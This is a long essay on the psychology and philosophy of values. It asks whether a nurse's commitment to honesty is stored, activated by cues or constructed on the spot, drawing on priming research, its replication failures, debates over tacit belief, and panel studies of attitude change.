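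The model also separates a passing influence from a lasting change. Suppose a colleague mentions the widow's grief just before the interviewer rings, so that it is certain to be among the three considerations. The nurse now says "tell her" only if the other two both favour it, and the probability falls to 21/36, or 58 per cent. By next month the remark no longer affects what comes to mind, and the probability is back at 82 per cent. If something instead turns one of her seven favourable considerations into an unfavourable one, the probability falls to 67 per cent and stays there. Someone who questioned her only on the first evening would think the colleague's remark was the larger change.

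The model is surely simpler than real minds, in which some considerations matter more than others and those that came to mind yesterday are probably more likely to come to mind today. The model also takes the ten considerations as given. "She has a right to know about her own life" sounds a lot like a value, and the model doesn't explain how the nurse came to have it.

### Values a person holds but does not think of

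Defenders of the activation view note that people often act against a value because it never came to mind. Someone can care about the environment and buy a television without thinking about how much electricity it uses. Oyserman describes a similar pattern in politics. People who value loyalty and authority tend to trust the government more, but only when thinking about a government function related to those values. The link appears when the question is about defence spending but not when it is about health care.

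Psychologists have tried to produce such effects deliberately by priming: exposing people to a cue that makes an idea easier to bring to mind, then giving them an apparently unrelated task. Verplanken and Holland (2002), in *Motivated decision-making*, reported six studies of how values affect behaviour, some of which used priming. In one of these, participants unscrambled 20 sets of words into sentences, and some participants were given words about the environment. All of them later chose between consumer products. Those given the environmental words paid more attention to environmental information, gave it more weight and chose greener products, but only if environmental values were central to how they saw themselves.

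The study supports activation because the words affected only people who already cared about the environment. Everyone in the primed group saw the same words, so if the words had created that concern, they should have done so in people who had little of it before. The result suggests that the words activated a concern that was already there. Verplanken and Holland found a related effect with altruism, in which people with central altruistic values gave in line with them when the researchers had made them more aware of themselves.

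Activating one value may also suppress another. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, tested this with Schwartz's circle, in which values on opposite sides conflict. Participants primed with achievement solved more of a puzzle and gave the experimenter less help, while those primed with benevolence did the reverse. Security primes made people tidier and less curious, and self-direction primes had the opposite effect. On this account, a nurse coming from a meeting about targets could be a little less likely to stop and help a colleague, even though nobody at the meeting spoke against helping.

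People can also fail to apply a value that is already active. An article in The Conversation reports that people are more likely to act on a value after thinking about a typical example of it than a rare but equally valid one. Recycling makes people think of the environment, but veganism may make them think of health or animals instead. For a nurse, telling a patient his test results is a typical example of honesty. The widow's question is an unusual one, and at four in the morning the nurse may see it as a matter of comfort instead.

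### Values without reasons

Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, tested the idea that values are truisms, meaning that people have few reasons ready for them. When participants analysed their reasons for particular values, their ratings of those values changed. That is hard to explain if they already had a good stock of reasons, because reviewing familiar reasons should not change their ratings. One might expect people to know why they hold their values if those values exist before anyone asks about them.

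Maio and Olson tested this explanation in a second experiment. When they gave participants supporting reasons, analysing reasons no longer changed the participants' values. In a third experiment, participants' value ratings predicted their related attitudes less well after they analysed their reasons than before, but only among people who habitually adjust their behaviour to fit the company they are in.

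In the Opinion Science interview *Values with Greg Maio*, Maio describes the combination as high agreement about values and a "low cognitive arsenal" for explaining them. The nurse could be certain that honesty matters but be unable to say why, except that it obviously does.

This evidence partly supports both activation and construction. The nurse has her conviction before she has reasons for it, so she can't be deriving it from reasons on the spot. But once she starts looking for reasons, she builds a new judgement out of whatever she finds, and it may differ from the old one. A research proposal listed by the grants database Grantome suggests that people can end up with both, with the older evaluation showing up on spontaneous measures and the constructed one when they deliberate. If so, watching her on the ward and interviewing her at length may give different answers about what she really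 values.

Having reasons for a value can also make it harder to dislodge. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) had some participants produce support for equality before reading a message that attacked it. These participants were less persuaded than those who had prepared no defence. So a nurse who had once worked out her reasons for valuing honesty might hold on to it longer against the dementia specialist than an equally convinced nurse who had never done so.

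### How well value priming has held up

Much of the experimental support for activation comes from priming, and psychologists have had great difficulty repeating some of the best-known priming results. Maio and Olson's work on truisms does not share this problem. These replication problems extend to the scrambled-sentence method. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* describes one of the earliest demonstrations, in which Srull and Wyer had people unscramble sentences about hostile behaviour and then judge a man named Donald from an ambiguous description. They rated him as more hostile than other participants did. When Randy McCarthy and colleagues (2018) coordinated more than 20 laboratories to repeat the study, the effect was close to zero.

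For values in particular, *Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations* reports on several established priming methods, with one study using a large online sample and the other a sample of the general population. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to go looking for a favourable result afterwards. They found no strong or consistent effect of priming on values, behaviour or intentions, although people's values still correlated with their choices.

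There is evidence on the other side too. *Priming Behavior* (2023) combined experiments on how primes affect behaviour and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which psychologists would call moderate. The figure held up when the researchers adjusted for journals' tendency to publish successful results. When doubts about priming spread, Maio and the psychologist Tim Kasser replied in RSA's *In search of a prime example* (2013) that it made little sense to question priming effects in a sweeping way.

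They have a point, since priming covers many different procedures. People reliably recognise "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", but it is a much bolder claim that a few scrambled words can change which television someone buys, and an average over all kinds of primes doesn't establish it. Statistical adjustments also can't correct every distortion in a published literature. The registered studies are fewer, but they tested values directly, so they should count for more here. Verplanken and Holland's result is therefore best treated as unconfirmed. Its most interesting finding, that the effect is limited to people for whom the values are central, needs the largest samples to verify because it depends on a difference between two groups' responses to the same prime.

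This evidence makes it doubtful that a faint cue, which people barely notice, is enough to make them act on a value. People may still act on a value only when they think of it, and an open reminder could still work. The nurse's change of conduct can be explained by her realising on the bus that she has been lying to the widow, without any cue from scrambled sentences.

Experiments that try to change values, instead of cueing them, have had more success. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, reviewed 25 of them and concluded that people's ratings or rankings of values can shift. But most of the participants were university students, and only a couple of the experiments included a follow-up weeks or months later. Russo and colleagues also warn that a cue can make someone rate a value as more important just because it has come to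 mind. Higher ratings on a questionnaire given right after the exercise could therefore reflect activation instead of change.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, published in September 2026, Rahman, Sadek and Desai tested whether a conversation can shift people's priorities when nobody is trying to shift them. They randomly divided 200 adults in the United States into four groups of 50. Three groups talked to a large language model (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini), and the control group read a fixed text of about 350 words that the researchers had compiled from the same three models' output.

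Each participant considered three real dilemmas taken from online requests for advice. In one, someone was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where their partner was happy. In another, a young man had signed a lease two hours away but provided most of the care for a disabled younger sibling. After reading each dilemma, participants wrote advice and answered a different part of Schwartz's questionnaire. They talked with an AI model only about the second of the three dilemmas. The conversation ended after at least five messages or at ten minutes, and the researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value.

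The main measure was how much weight people gave to values with a personal focus, such as achievement and independence, compared with values with a social focus, such as security and care for others. Ratings ran from 1 to 6. Compared with the control group, people moved towards the personal side by 0.43 points after talking to ChatGPT, 0.38 after Claude and 0.31 after Gemini. These shifts equal 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, about the same as earlier experimenters got by naming and promoting particular values. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for success and status, and raw ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

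By the third dilemma, about six minutes later and with no AI involved, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. About a third of the narrowing came from the control group, whose scores drifted towards the personal side throughout. The chatbot groups had therefore returned only part of the way to their starting scores.

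It is also unclear what in the conversation caused the shift. People who chatted spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than people who read, and they had to put their thoughts into words. Either difference might have contributed. The considerations the models tended to raise may have contributed too, since participants' advice reused words and ideas from their own chats. But participants who reused more of this material did not shift more, and participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict who shifted.

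Rahman and colleagues interpret the result as activation. They argue that a person's underlying ranking of values changes slowly, while a conversation changes which values are prominent as she forms a judgement. The sampling model predicts the same pattern. A chat that brings career considerations to mind would tilt the next answer without changing the stock of considerations, just as the colleague's remark about grief did with the nurse. The experiment is good evidence that priorities can move for a few minutes without lasting change, but the results fit both views. It also relied on what people reported about themselves, so it is unclear whether they would have acted differently.

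### Telling construction from activation

A shift that fades is compatible with both views, and so is a cue that works only on people who already care. Verplanken and Holland's green consumers may have already held a value that the words activated, or they may have had more environmental considerations in memory for the words to bring to mind. Better tests would use cases where the two views predict different answers.

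One such test is to give someone all the relevant information and then ask the question in two ways. Her replies should match if she already holds an answer and only needs a reminder, but they may differ if she constructs one when asked. The student with the bets failed this test for a preference. To test a value, a researcher could ask nurses to choose between a ward that never deceives its patients and a better-staffed ward that sometimes does, and also ask them to put a price on each ward separately.

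Another test would vary the order in which nurses hear the same facts. Half could hear about the widow's grief first and her right to the truth second, and the other half could hear the reverse. All of them would then have plenty of time to think. On the activation view, both halves should arrive at the same spread of answers once honesty is fully in mind. On the construction view, what they heard first may still affect their answers, as the 1,600 points affected the student's prices. Neither result would settle the question for every value, because people may well retrieve their answer to "Is it all right to steal from patients?" and construct their answer about the widow.

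Defenders of values can accept that there is much construction and deny that it threatens values. They can reply that if the nurse builds her answers from the same stock of considerations every time, then having that stock is how she values honesty. She reliably leans towards the truth, she can explain herself, and she would be a different nurse if the stock changed. Superficialists, who take a belief or value to be a pattern of dispositions, would readily agree, because they don't think it matters whether the rule "do not lie to patients" is stored in her head.

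The reply works well for the colleague at nine to one and fairly well for the nurse at seven to three. It doesn't work for someone at five to five, whose ingredients are stable but favor neither side. This makes having a value a matter of degree, and it means that some questions about what a person values have no answer until she gives one.

A person's stable dispositions may also not amount to a value. The student, for example, reliably chose one bet but reliably paid more for the other. Martin and Lembo (2020), in *On the Other Side of Values*, recall another case from Gunnar Myrdal's research in the American South. White landowners earnestly told him how important honesty was to them, but also bragged about cheating Black people. A defender of activation might say that their honesty was not activated when they dealt with people outside their own group. Martin and Lembo answer that there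 could be further exceptions, such as white neighbours the landowners thought undeserving of the truth, and that eventually nobody could define the principle without listing the occasions on which the landowners followed it.

Martin and Lembo doubt that people invoke abstract values much outside interviews. They also object to rescuing the concept by calling whatever drives behaviour a value, since a rock rolling downhill would then have values too. Anyone who claims that the landowners valued honesty therefore has to say beforehand when that value should affect their conduct, and accept that they did not hold it if it doesn't. Likewise, the nurse's steady 82 per cent is not evidence that she values honesty unless it extends to the patients she would find easiest to deceive.

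## The view that values rest on a background no one represents

When the nurse hides the surprise party from the man on her ward, it doesn't occur to her that she is breaking her rule against lying, because she already understood the rule to be about something else. Defenders of this view think that much of what people value similarly guides their actions and their understanding of their own principles without being stored in memory as an explicit statement.

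### A chess program that brings its queen out early

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard a chess programmer say of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually chase the program's queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "get the queen out early".

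*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways a machine could have a goal that is not stated anywhere in it. One depends on the order in which the program does things. Suppose a chess program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other piece has a good enough move. If it scores moves largely by how aggressive they are, few opening moves will score well, so it will get to the queen much too early, even though its designer might have expected this order to keep the queen at home.

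The goal may also depend on the program's surroundings. Cummins could direct a visitor to his house using only left turns, right turns and a parked car as a landmark. The directions would work without stating where the house is, because they rely on the layout of the streets. Similarly, a program might have weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents might exploit them in ways that force its queen out. Cummins thinks the goal in that case really belongs to the opponent.

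The chess program might instead contain an instruction to bring the queen out early, and carry it out. Cummins denies that even this program believes it should bring the queen out early. The program represents where the pieces are, but it only executes the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. He thinks a belief must at least be usable as a premise in reasoning and open to evidence, and the instruction is neither.

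The nurse's honesty could be inexplicit in similar ways. She may never consider a comforting lie about a test result because she always opens the chart and reads from it before she thinks about how the patient will feel. Her honesty may also depend partly on the ward, where the results are on a screen and colleagues would notice if she made one up. If she took a job visiting patients at home, she might become less honest without any change in her mind. By Cummins's standard, her habit of reading from the chart does not count as a belief that she ought to tell the truth unless she can also reason from that belief and revise it in response to evidence.

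Dennett later distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation, as Spitzer (2016) explains in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. An explicit representation is a physical item that has some content and that the system containing it can use. A system implicitly represents anything that its explicit representations logically imply. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. Dennett illustrates tacit representation with a pocket calculator, which computes that 2 + 2 is 4 without looking up any rule, because engineers built its circuits to conform to arithmetic.

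| Dennett's term | A possible example in the nurse |
|---|---|
| Explicit | A stored rule, "do not lie to patients" |
| Implicit | "Do not lie to the patient in bed 6", which follows from the rule once she knows that he is a patient |
| Tacit | Whatever makes her stop mid-sentence when she hears herself shading a prognosis |

Dennett's "tacit" is narrower than "tacit commitment", which also includes what he calls implicit. Philosophers who write about tacit belief usually mean his implicit kind. Spitzer argues that the calculator's circuits count as representations, since they carry information about how to do arithmetic and have the function of doing so. If she is right, people represent their background in some sense, but not as statements they could consult.

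### The problem of tacit belief

Eric Schwitzgebel's argument against stored beliefs targets a strong form of representationalism, in the spirit of the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2025) attributes four theses to this view. Presence holds that someone who believes a thing normally has a representation with exactly that content. Discreteness holds that the representation is either present or absent, and almost never partly present. Kinematics holds that beliefs and desires produce actions and further beliefs by interacting according to their contents. Specificity holds that when someone acts for a reason, particular beliefs and desires produce the action, rather than closely related ones.

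Suppose Cynthia believes there are a few beers in her fridge. Presumably she also believes there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, fewer than 102, and so on. She would agree to each of these claims if asked, would be surprised to find it false, and relies on it in what she does. If she believes all of them, she has infinitely many beliefs, and she can't be storing each one separately.

Representationalists responded by dividing beliefs into core beliefs, which the mind stores, and tacit beliefs, which a person can quickly derive from the core ones. Cynthia might store only "there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door". She can quickly work out from that and a few other facts that the fridge contains beer, that the beer is cheap and that there are fewer than 101 bottles.

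Schwitzgebel objects that this gives up most of what Presence claimed. Someone could describe Cynthia's beer by its location, price, brand, number and so on. With nine such features and ten possibilities for each, she would have a billion beliefs about it, and storing even 1 per cent of them would take 10 million representations. Few of her beliefs would therefore match a stored representation exactly, although representationalists tend to present such a match as the normal case. People also don't distinguish between core beliefs and closely related ones when they say what Cynthia believes.

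The retreat to a core also implies that people have too many beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, but few people believed it before they did the sum. Worse, in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a person with two contradictory beliefs might tacitly believe every proposition.

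Schwitzgebel's remaining objection is that there is no evidence for such a division in the mind. Cynthia might store that there is beer in the fridge, or that there is Lucky Lager in it, or both, or neither. He doubts that we could find out which with existing methods. She might answer a question about one faster than a question about the other, but that could be because she understood its words faster.

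### The case for stored beliefs

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, had already answered an earlier version of this argument, which concerned beliefs about the number of planets. They treat the question of which beliefs a person stores as empirical. Other things being equal, people should retrieve a stored belief faster than they can infer a new one, so someone who has stored "there are eight planets" should confirm it faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". They admit that speed alone is an imperfect guide. Recalling an old password may take longer than judging whether the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents named Bush, which hardly anyone has considered before.

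Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think that stored beliefs can explain why it is often hard to say whether somebody believes something. A belief may be in memory but difficult to reach, or available to some mental processes and not to others. The mind may also keep its beliefs in separate fragments. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, describes an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who thought that a street and a railway were roughly parallel, but also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. Different situations drew on different fragments, so he never used all three beliefs together. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that a theory like theirs will often clash with ordinary judgements about what people believe, but they would rather follow the science of belief.

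Their case for representations starts from causation. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. They argue that a disposition to act likewise needs a mental event to set it off, and that the activation of a representation is the natural candidate. They also cite a card-sorting experiment in which people who had to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts. The two piles contain the same cards, so the difference must come from how people represented the task.

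In another experiment, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then saw a 3 too briefly to be aware of it. The unnoticed 3 made them quicker to respond to an 8, but an unnoticed 8 didn't make them quicker to respond to a 3. One might expect a simple association between the numbers to work in both directions, whereas an inference from the sentence goes only from 3 to 8.

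Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also appeal to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having beliefs that clash. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to tell others that a tedious task was fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. On this account, lying without a good excuse clashed with their belief that they were good people, and they resolved the clash by coming to think that the task really was fun. Attempts to repeat dissonance experiments have had mixed results, so the card sorters are probably better evidence.

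Schwitzgebel replies in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that explanatory depth is no advantage when the evidence doesn't support the deeper explanation. Something in the brain explains why extraverts behave as they do, but nobody concludes that they have an internal switch set to "E". He allows that a matching representation might turn out to be present whenever someone believes something, but he refuses to define belief as having that representation.

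The experiments suggest that people represent some of what they believe, and that the form of the representation matters. But the card sorters had just heard their instructions, so they would naturally have them in mind. No comparable evidence suggests that Cynthia stores "there are fewer than 101 bottles", and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum needn't claim that she does, because she could infer it. So representationalists have a good case that people store some beliefs, but a much weaker case for any particular line between the beliefs people store and those they could work out.

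### Extending the argument to values

This dispute is about belief, and it carries over to values only if valuing is a similar kind of state. Both sides accept something close to that. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum assume that a theory of belief will fit other attitudes. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, offers a single account of all attitudes. He argues that to have an attitude is mainly to fit a stereotype, meaning the cluster of dispositions that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of it. For example, a man who values his marriage will say that he does, put time into working through tensions, not seriously consider an affair, and feel alarm if his wife's attitude seems to have changed.

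Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, make plans to get more molybdenum, and feel pleased when they succeed. He thinks we would rightly say that they value molybdenum over gold, even if they turned out to be made of balsa wood all the way through. A representationalist can reply that this shows only how we use the word "value". But that use seems reasonable if we want to predict how the aliens will behave.

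He also describes a neighbour, Ethan, who owned an expensive new pickup truck but said he couldn't afford a four-year college. If Ethan generally lived that way, it makes little difference whether we say that he valued the truck more than the education, wanted it more, or believed it was more important. These attitudes involve mostly the same dispositions, so it is easier to apply an argument about belief to values.

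Cynthia's tacit beliefs follow from what she already believes, with the help of a little arithmetic or knowledge of beer, but a verdict about a case like the widow's may not follow from a value in the same way. If reaching the verdict takes fresh judgement, the argument does not extend to it.

Schwitzgebel's account works well for blood types. The nurse is committed to not inventing one for any patient on any day. She can't be storing a separate commitment for each case, so representationalists need a core for her values, just as they did for Cynthia's beer. Schwitzgebel doesn't need one. On his account, holding the commitment consists of having dispositions such as looking up the blood type when a patient asks, refusing to guess, and being shocked if a colleague guesses.

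The widow is a harder case. While the nurse is telling her every evening that her dead husband is on his way, the nurse would still say sincerely that she never lies to patients, and she would object if a colleague did. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* argues that a simple yes or no often misdescribes people whose words and conduct diverge. He compares them to a woman who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. We can say when she is honest and when she isn't, and there is no further fact about whether she is an honest person. On this view, the nurse only partly believes that she owes the widow the truth. Levi would say that she is fully committed to that belief but fails to live up to it. A representationalist might say that she has the rule in memory but doesn't retrieve it at the bedside.

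Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, accepts that people show their dispositions only when nothing interferes. A stingy man can fully believe that there is beer in his fridge and still not offer any to a thirsty guest. Similarly, a nurse who lied with a gun to her head could value honesty as much as ever. Schwitzgebel's view would be empty if he could excuse every lapse this way, but an excuse is plausible only if the lapse doesn't lead us to expect many others. A lie the nurse repeats every evening for weeks is therefore hard to excuse.

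If values are broad patterns of this kind, people can be wrong about their own. In his 2022 article, Schwitzgebel objects that answers to a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire show what people say they value, when they may live quite differently.

### Hinges, a web and a set of capacities

The nurse could state her commitment about blood types as soon as someone asked. Other philosophers have described a background that is harder to put into words and that even her stated rule depends on.

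Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* (1969), published from notes he wrote in the last eighteen months of his life, discusses statements such as "I have two hands" and "the earth existed long before I was born", which the philosopher G. E. Moore had claimed to know. Wittgenstein thought "know" was the wrong word, since in ordinary life nobody checks such things or could say what would count against them. He argued that people can doubt or investigate one thing only if they leave others alone, just as a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. People rarely learn these hinges as statements. Wittgenstein asks why he doesn't make sure he has two feet before he gets up from a chair, and answers that there is no reason and he simply doesn't.

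One of the nurse's hinges might be that her patients have minds and can be deceived. She has never had reason to think about this, but she could not ask whether to lie to the widow without assuming it. A remark in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* is closer to the surprise party case. Someone asks a man to teach the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. The person who asked says, "I didn't mean that sort of game," and this can be true even if dice never crossed their mind. Likewise, the nurse can truthfully say that she didn't mean surprise parties.

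In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine described a person's beliefs as a fabric, which he later called a web, that touches experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with the web, people can choose which belief to give up, and they usually change as little as possible. The laws of logic lie near the centre and are among the last beliefs people give up, but Quine thought that any belief could be revised. In a later essay on moral values, he argued that observation does not check ethics as it checks science, so moral judgements have to rely mostly on their fit with one another. If so, someone who wanted to change the nurse's view of the widow would have to show that it clashed with her other values, because no observation could refute it by itself.

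John Searle's *Intentionality* (1983) accepts that any belief or desire depends on a web of others, which Searle calls the Network, but argues that the Network itself depends on a Background of capacities that are not representations. "Cut" means the same thing in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", yet people know to use a mower for the grass and a knife for the cake. We could add a rule about which tool to use, but people would need some understanding to apply that rule, and to apply any further rule we added. Searle concludes that the explanation has to end in abilities. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he also treats unconscious beliefs as capacities. On that view, while the nurse is asleep, even her rule against lying is only a capacity to have certain conscious thoughts.

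Cummins describes something similar in people who repair appliances. A novice believes that an appliance won't start if it is unplugged and reasons from this that he should check the plug, while an expert just checks it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose work Spitzer discusses, thought that everyday common sense consists of skills like this. Someone choosing a present to take to a dinner party may consider flowers, but doesn't consider twenty cans of tuna.

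These accounts differ on whether the background consists of commitments. Everything in Quine's web is a belief that a person accepts and could revise, so it is made up of commitments. Searle's capacities are not commitments, since a capacity has no content to accept or reject. If the nurse lost her sense of when a patient is joking, she would apply her rule badly, but she would not have given up a commitment. Some readers of Wittgenstein take hinges to be propositions that people accept without evidence, while others, such as Danièle Moyal-Sharrock, take them to be ways of acting that resemble propositions only when somebody writes them down. Wittgenstein himself thought that at least some of what stands fast can change, and he compared it to a river bed, which shifts more slowly than the water.

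Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, question whether the background has separate parts to count. They call the whole set of a person's unconscious psychological dispositions her "Worldview", and they deny that it contains one disposition for each belief we attribute to her or that it divides neatly into beliefs and desires. On their view, when we say what someone believes or wants, we offer a simplified model of the whole. It could therefore be accurate to say that someone has a commitment about surprise parties even if she has no separate disposition that corresponds to it.

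### Believing something and being ready to believe it

The greatest difficulty for this view comes from a distinction Robert Audi drew in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994). Someone with a dispositional belief already believes something even when she isn't thinking about it, while someone with a disposition to believe is only ready to form the belief when the matter comes up. Most people are disposed to believe that 112 is not divisible by 3, but they don't believe it until they add up the digits.

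Schwitzgebel uses this distinction against representationalists. If their only test for tacit belief is whether a person could quickly derive the claim, they must count both states as tacit belief. The distinction also weakens an argument often made by defenders of the background, that people would agree at once to things they have never considered. Such agreement is weak evidence of a prior commitment, because people may also agree at once to something they have only just worked out.

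A better test would be whether the supposed commitment made any difference before someone raised it. Cynthia's belief that she has fewer than 100 bottles of beer does, because she buys more before a large party and would be astonished to find the fridge packed. By contrast, hardly anything people do depends on whether 112 is divisible by 3. The nurse's commitment about blood types passes this test because it already shows in how she works and in what would shock her.

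Her verdict about the recording of the husband's voice may well fail it. Until the family asked her to play the recording to the widow each evening, perhaps nothing she did or felt depended on that verdict. She then had to decide whether playing it would deceive the widow, and whether that mattered more than a peaceful night. It is hard to claim that she already had the answer if hearing about the widow's grief first might have changed her decision.

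A defender can reply that the nurse was honest all along and that her verdict expresses that honesty. This works if honesty, together with the facts, leaves her only one answer. If an equally honest nurse could have agreed to play the recording, the refusal was not already part of this nurse's honesty. The defender could instead appeal to normative commitment and say that the nurse was answerable for the right verdict before she reached it. Perhaps she was, but what she owed the widow doesn't show what was already in her mind or habits.

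The boundary between holding a commitment and being ready to form one is not sharp, as Schwitzgebel acknowledges, and a person can cross it. After refusing two such requests, the nurse may be dismayed to hear that a colleague has agreed to a third, and by then she does hold the commitment. But if the dementia specialist had persuaded her before the first request that the recording was harmless, he would have influenced a commitment as she formed it, not overturned one she already had. If we treated every verdict she was ready to reach as a value she already held, we would wrongly conclude that one of her values had failed to resist him.

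## Whether values last over the years

If the nurse ranks honesty the same among her values at fifty as she did at thirty, that value has persisted. Researchers look for such persistence with panel surveys, in which interviewers ask the same people the same questions several times over a number of years. Many people give a different answer the second time, but researchers can learn little about their values from that alone, because the new answer may last for decades or change again by the next interview.

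### Two models of a changed answer

Suppose an interviewer asks the nurse how strongly she agrees that staff may tell confused patients comforting falsehoods, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). She answers 2. Two years later, shortly after the dementia specialist has given a talk on her ward, she answers 4. In the settled dispositions model, the 4 is a temporary departure from her baseline, and she will return to that baseline once the talk's effect fades. In the active updating model, the talk moved her baseline, so she will start from 4 next time.

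*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) writes the two models as equations. In these equations, *yₜ* is a person's answer at interview *t*, and *vₜ* is whatever influences that answer for the first time, such as a recent talk or a misheard question.

Active updating: *yₜ* = *yₜ₋₁* + *vₜ*

Settled dispositions: *yₜ* = *U* + *vₜ*

Under active updating, each answer builds on the previous one, so an influence at one interview carries over into all later ones. If people instead have settled dispositions, the influence disappears because every answer starts again from the person's baseline, *U*.

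Researchers need at least three interviews to tell these apart. If the nurse has a settled disposition, her first two answers are equally good guides to her third, because each is the same baseline plus a passing departure. If she is updating, her second answer makes the first redundant, since it already contains whatever has lasted. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two possibilities in one equation for the expected third answer:

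E(*y₃*) = α + φβ*y₂* + (1 − φ)β*y₁*

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and φ (phi) is the weight on the more recent of the two. If α is 0 and β is 1, the nurse's answers of 2 and then 4 give a predicted third answer of 3 when φ is 0.5, 3.2 when φ is 0.6, and 4 when φ is 1. When φ is 1, her first answer has no effect on the prediction.

Converse made a similar comparison and concluded that most people had no opinion to report. The settled dispositions model allows for this, since a person's answers can return to the same baseline every time and still be hard to predict. A low β indicates answers like these.

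### What the American panels found

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The survey interviewed three groups of people three times each, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. For 75 items, about 40 per cent, a model with φ fixed at 0.5 did better than one that let φ vary, so those items gave no evidence of updating. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

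One question was whether a woman who became pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Its φ of 0.62 was higher than that of three-quarters of the items. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have given their new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the surplus of 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. The true figure may be about twice as high, because we would also expect 147 if 37 people, still under 2 per cent of the sample, had changed for good and the other 220 had split evenly.

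In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley 2021), the same two sociologists tested the models in another way. They asked how well each model reproduces the pattern of all three answers, not just the last. The more general version of their updating model is

*y₃* = α₃ + ρ*y₂* + *U* + ε₃

with a matching equation for the second answer. The term ε₃ is a passing departure, and ρ (rho) carries part of one answer over into the next. Setting ρ to zero gives the settled dispositions model. They treated each item in each panel as a separate case, which made 536 cases. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of them and active updating in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. Sixty-nine items favoured settled dispositions in all three panels. Only three favoured updating in all three: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and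 having a gun at home. The gun is a useful check on the method, since a gun that someone buys stays in the house until he gets rid of it.

The share of items that fit the settled-dispositions model better is larger than in the first study, partly because Kiley and Vaisey pooled the three panels in that study, so lasting change in one panel could count against classing an item as settled. Vaisey and Kiley also point out that adding or removing a few people can change which model fits an item better. So neither percentage measures how many people change. A small minority can be enough to make the updating model fit better, and a few people may have changed for good even on an item that the settled model fits better.

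### Which answers changed for good

Some of the lasting changes had outside support. Someone who starts going to church, for example, makes friends there who make it easier to keep going. Active updating, in which changes last, fitted better than settled dispositions in half of the cases about religious behaviour and 41 per cent of those about social behaviour. Settled dispositions fitted better in 86 to 91 per cent of cases about civil liberties, gender and trust in other people. Americans were also more likely to make a lasting change in their political party than in whether they saw themselves as liberal or conservative.

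In other cases, what people were judging had changed. For confidence in the federal executive branch, φ was 0.95 in the panel that ran from 2008 to 2012, when Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush, and 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within Obama's presidency. A voter could lose confidence in the executive branch in 2009 while judging both presidents by the same values.

Gay rights is a better candidate for a change in what people valued. Kiley and Vaisey found updating on all six items about it, at a time when leading politicians were changing sides and the issue was constantly in the news. Support for legalising marijuana was also rising, but it seems that few individuals changed their minds and that younger people with different views replaced older ones.

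A few private convictions changed without such publicity, including views on the morality of premarital sex and on whether children should learn to obey or to think for themselves. These items are among the closest to values in the survey, although only a small proportion of people changed their views on them. After the age of 30, people showed no lasting change in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. But older people changed more than younger ones on whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because the question had become a practical one for them.

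### Longer panels and small changes

Other researchers doubted that four years was long enough. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) analysed 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries. His model gave each person their own trend, so someone could become steadily more or less religious over the years while still fluctuating between interviews. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reanalysed his data together with the American panels and reports that 297 of the 428 measures favoured this model. Another 112 favoured settled dispositions, none favoured active updating, and the rest were unclear.

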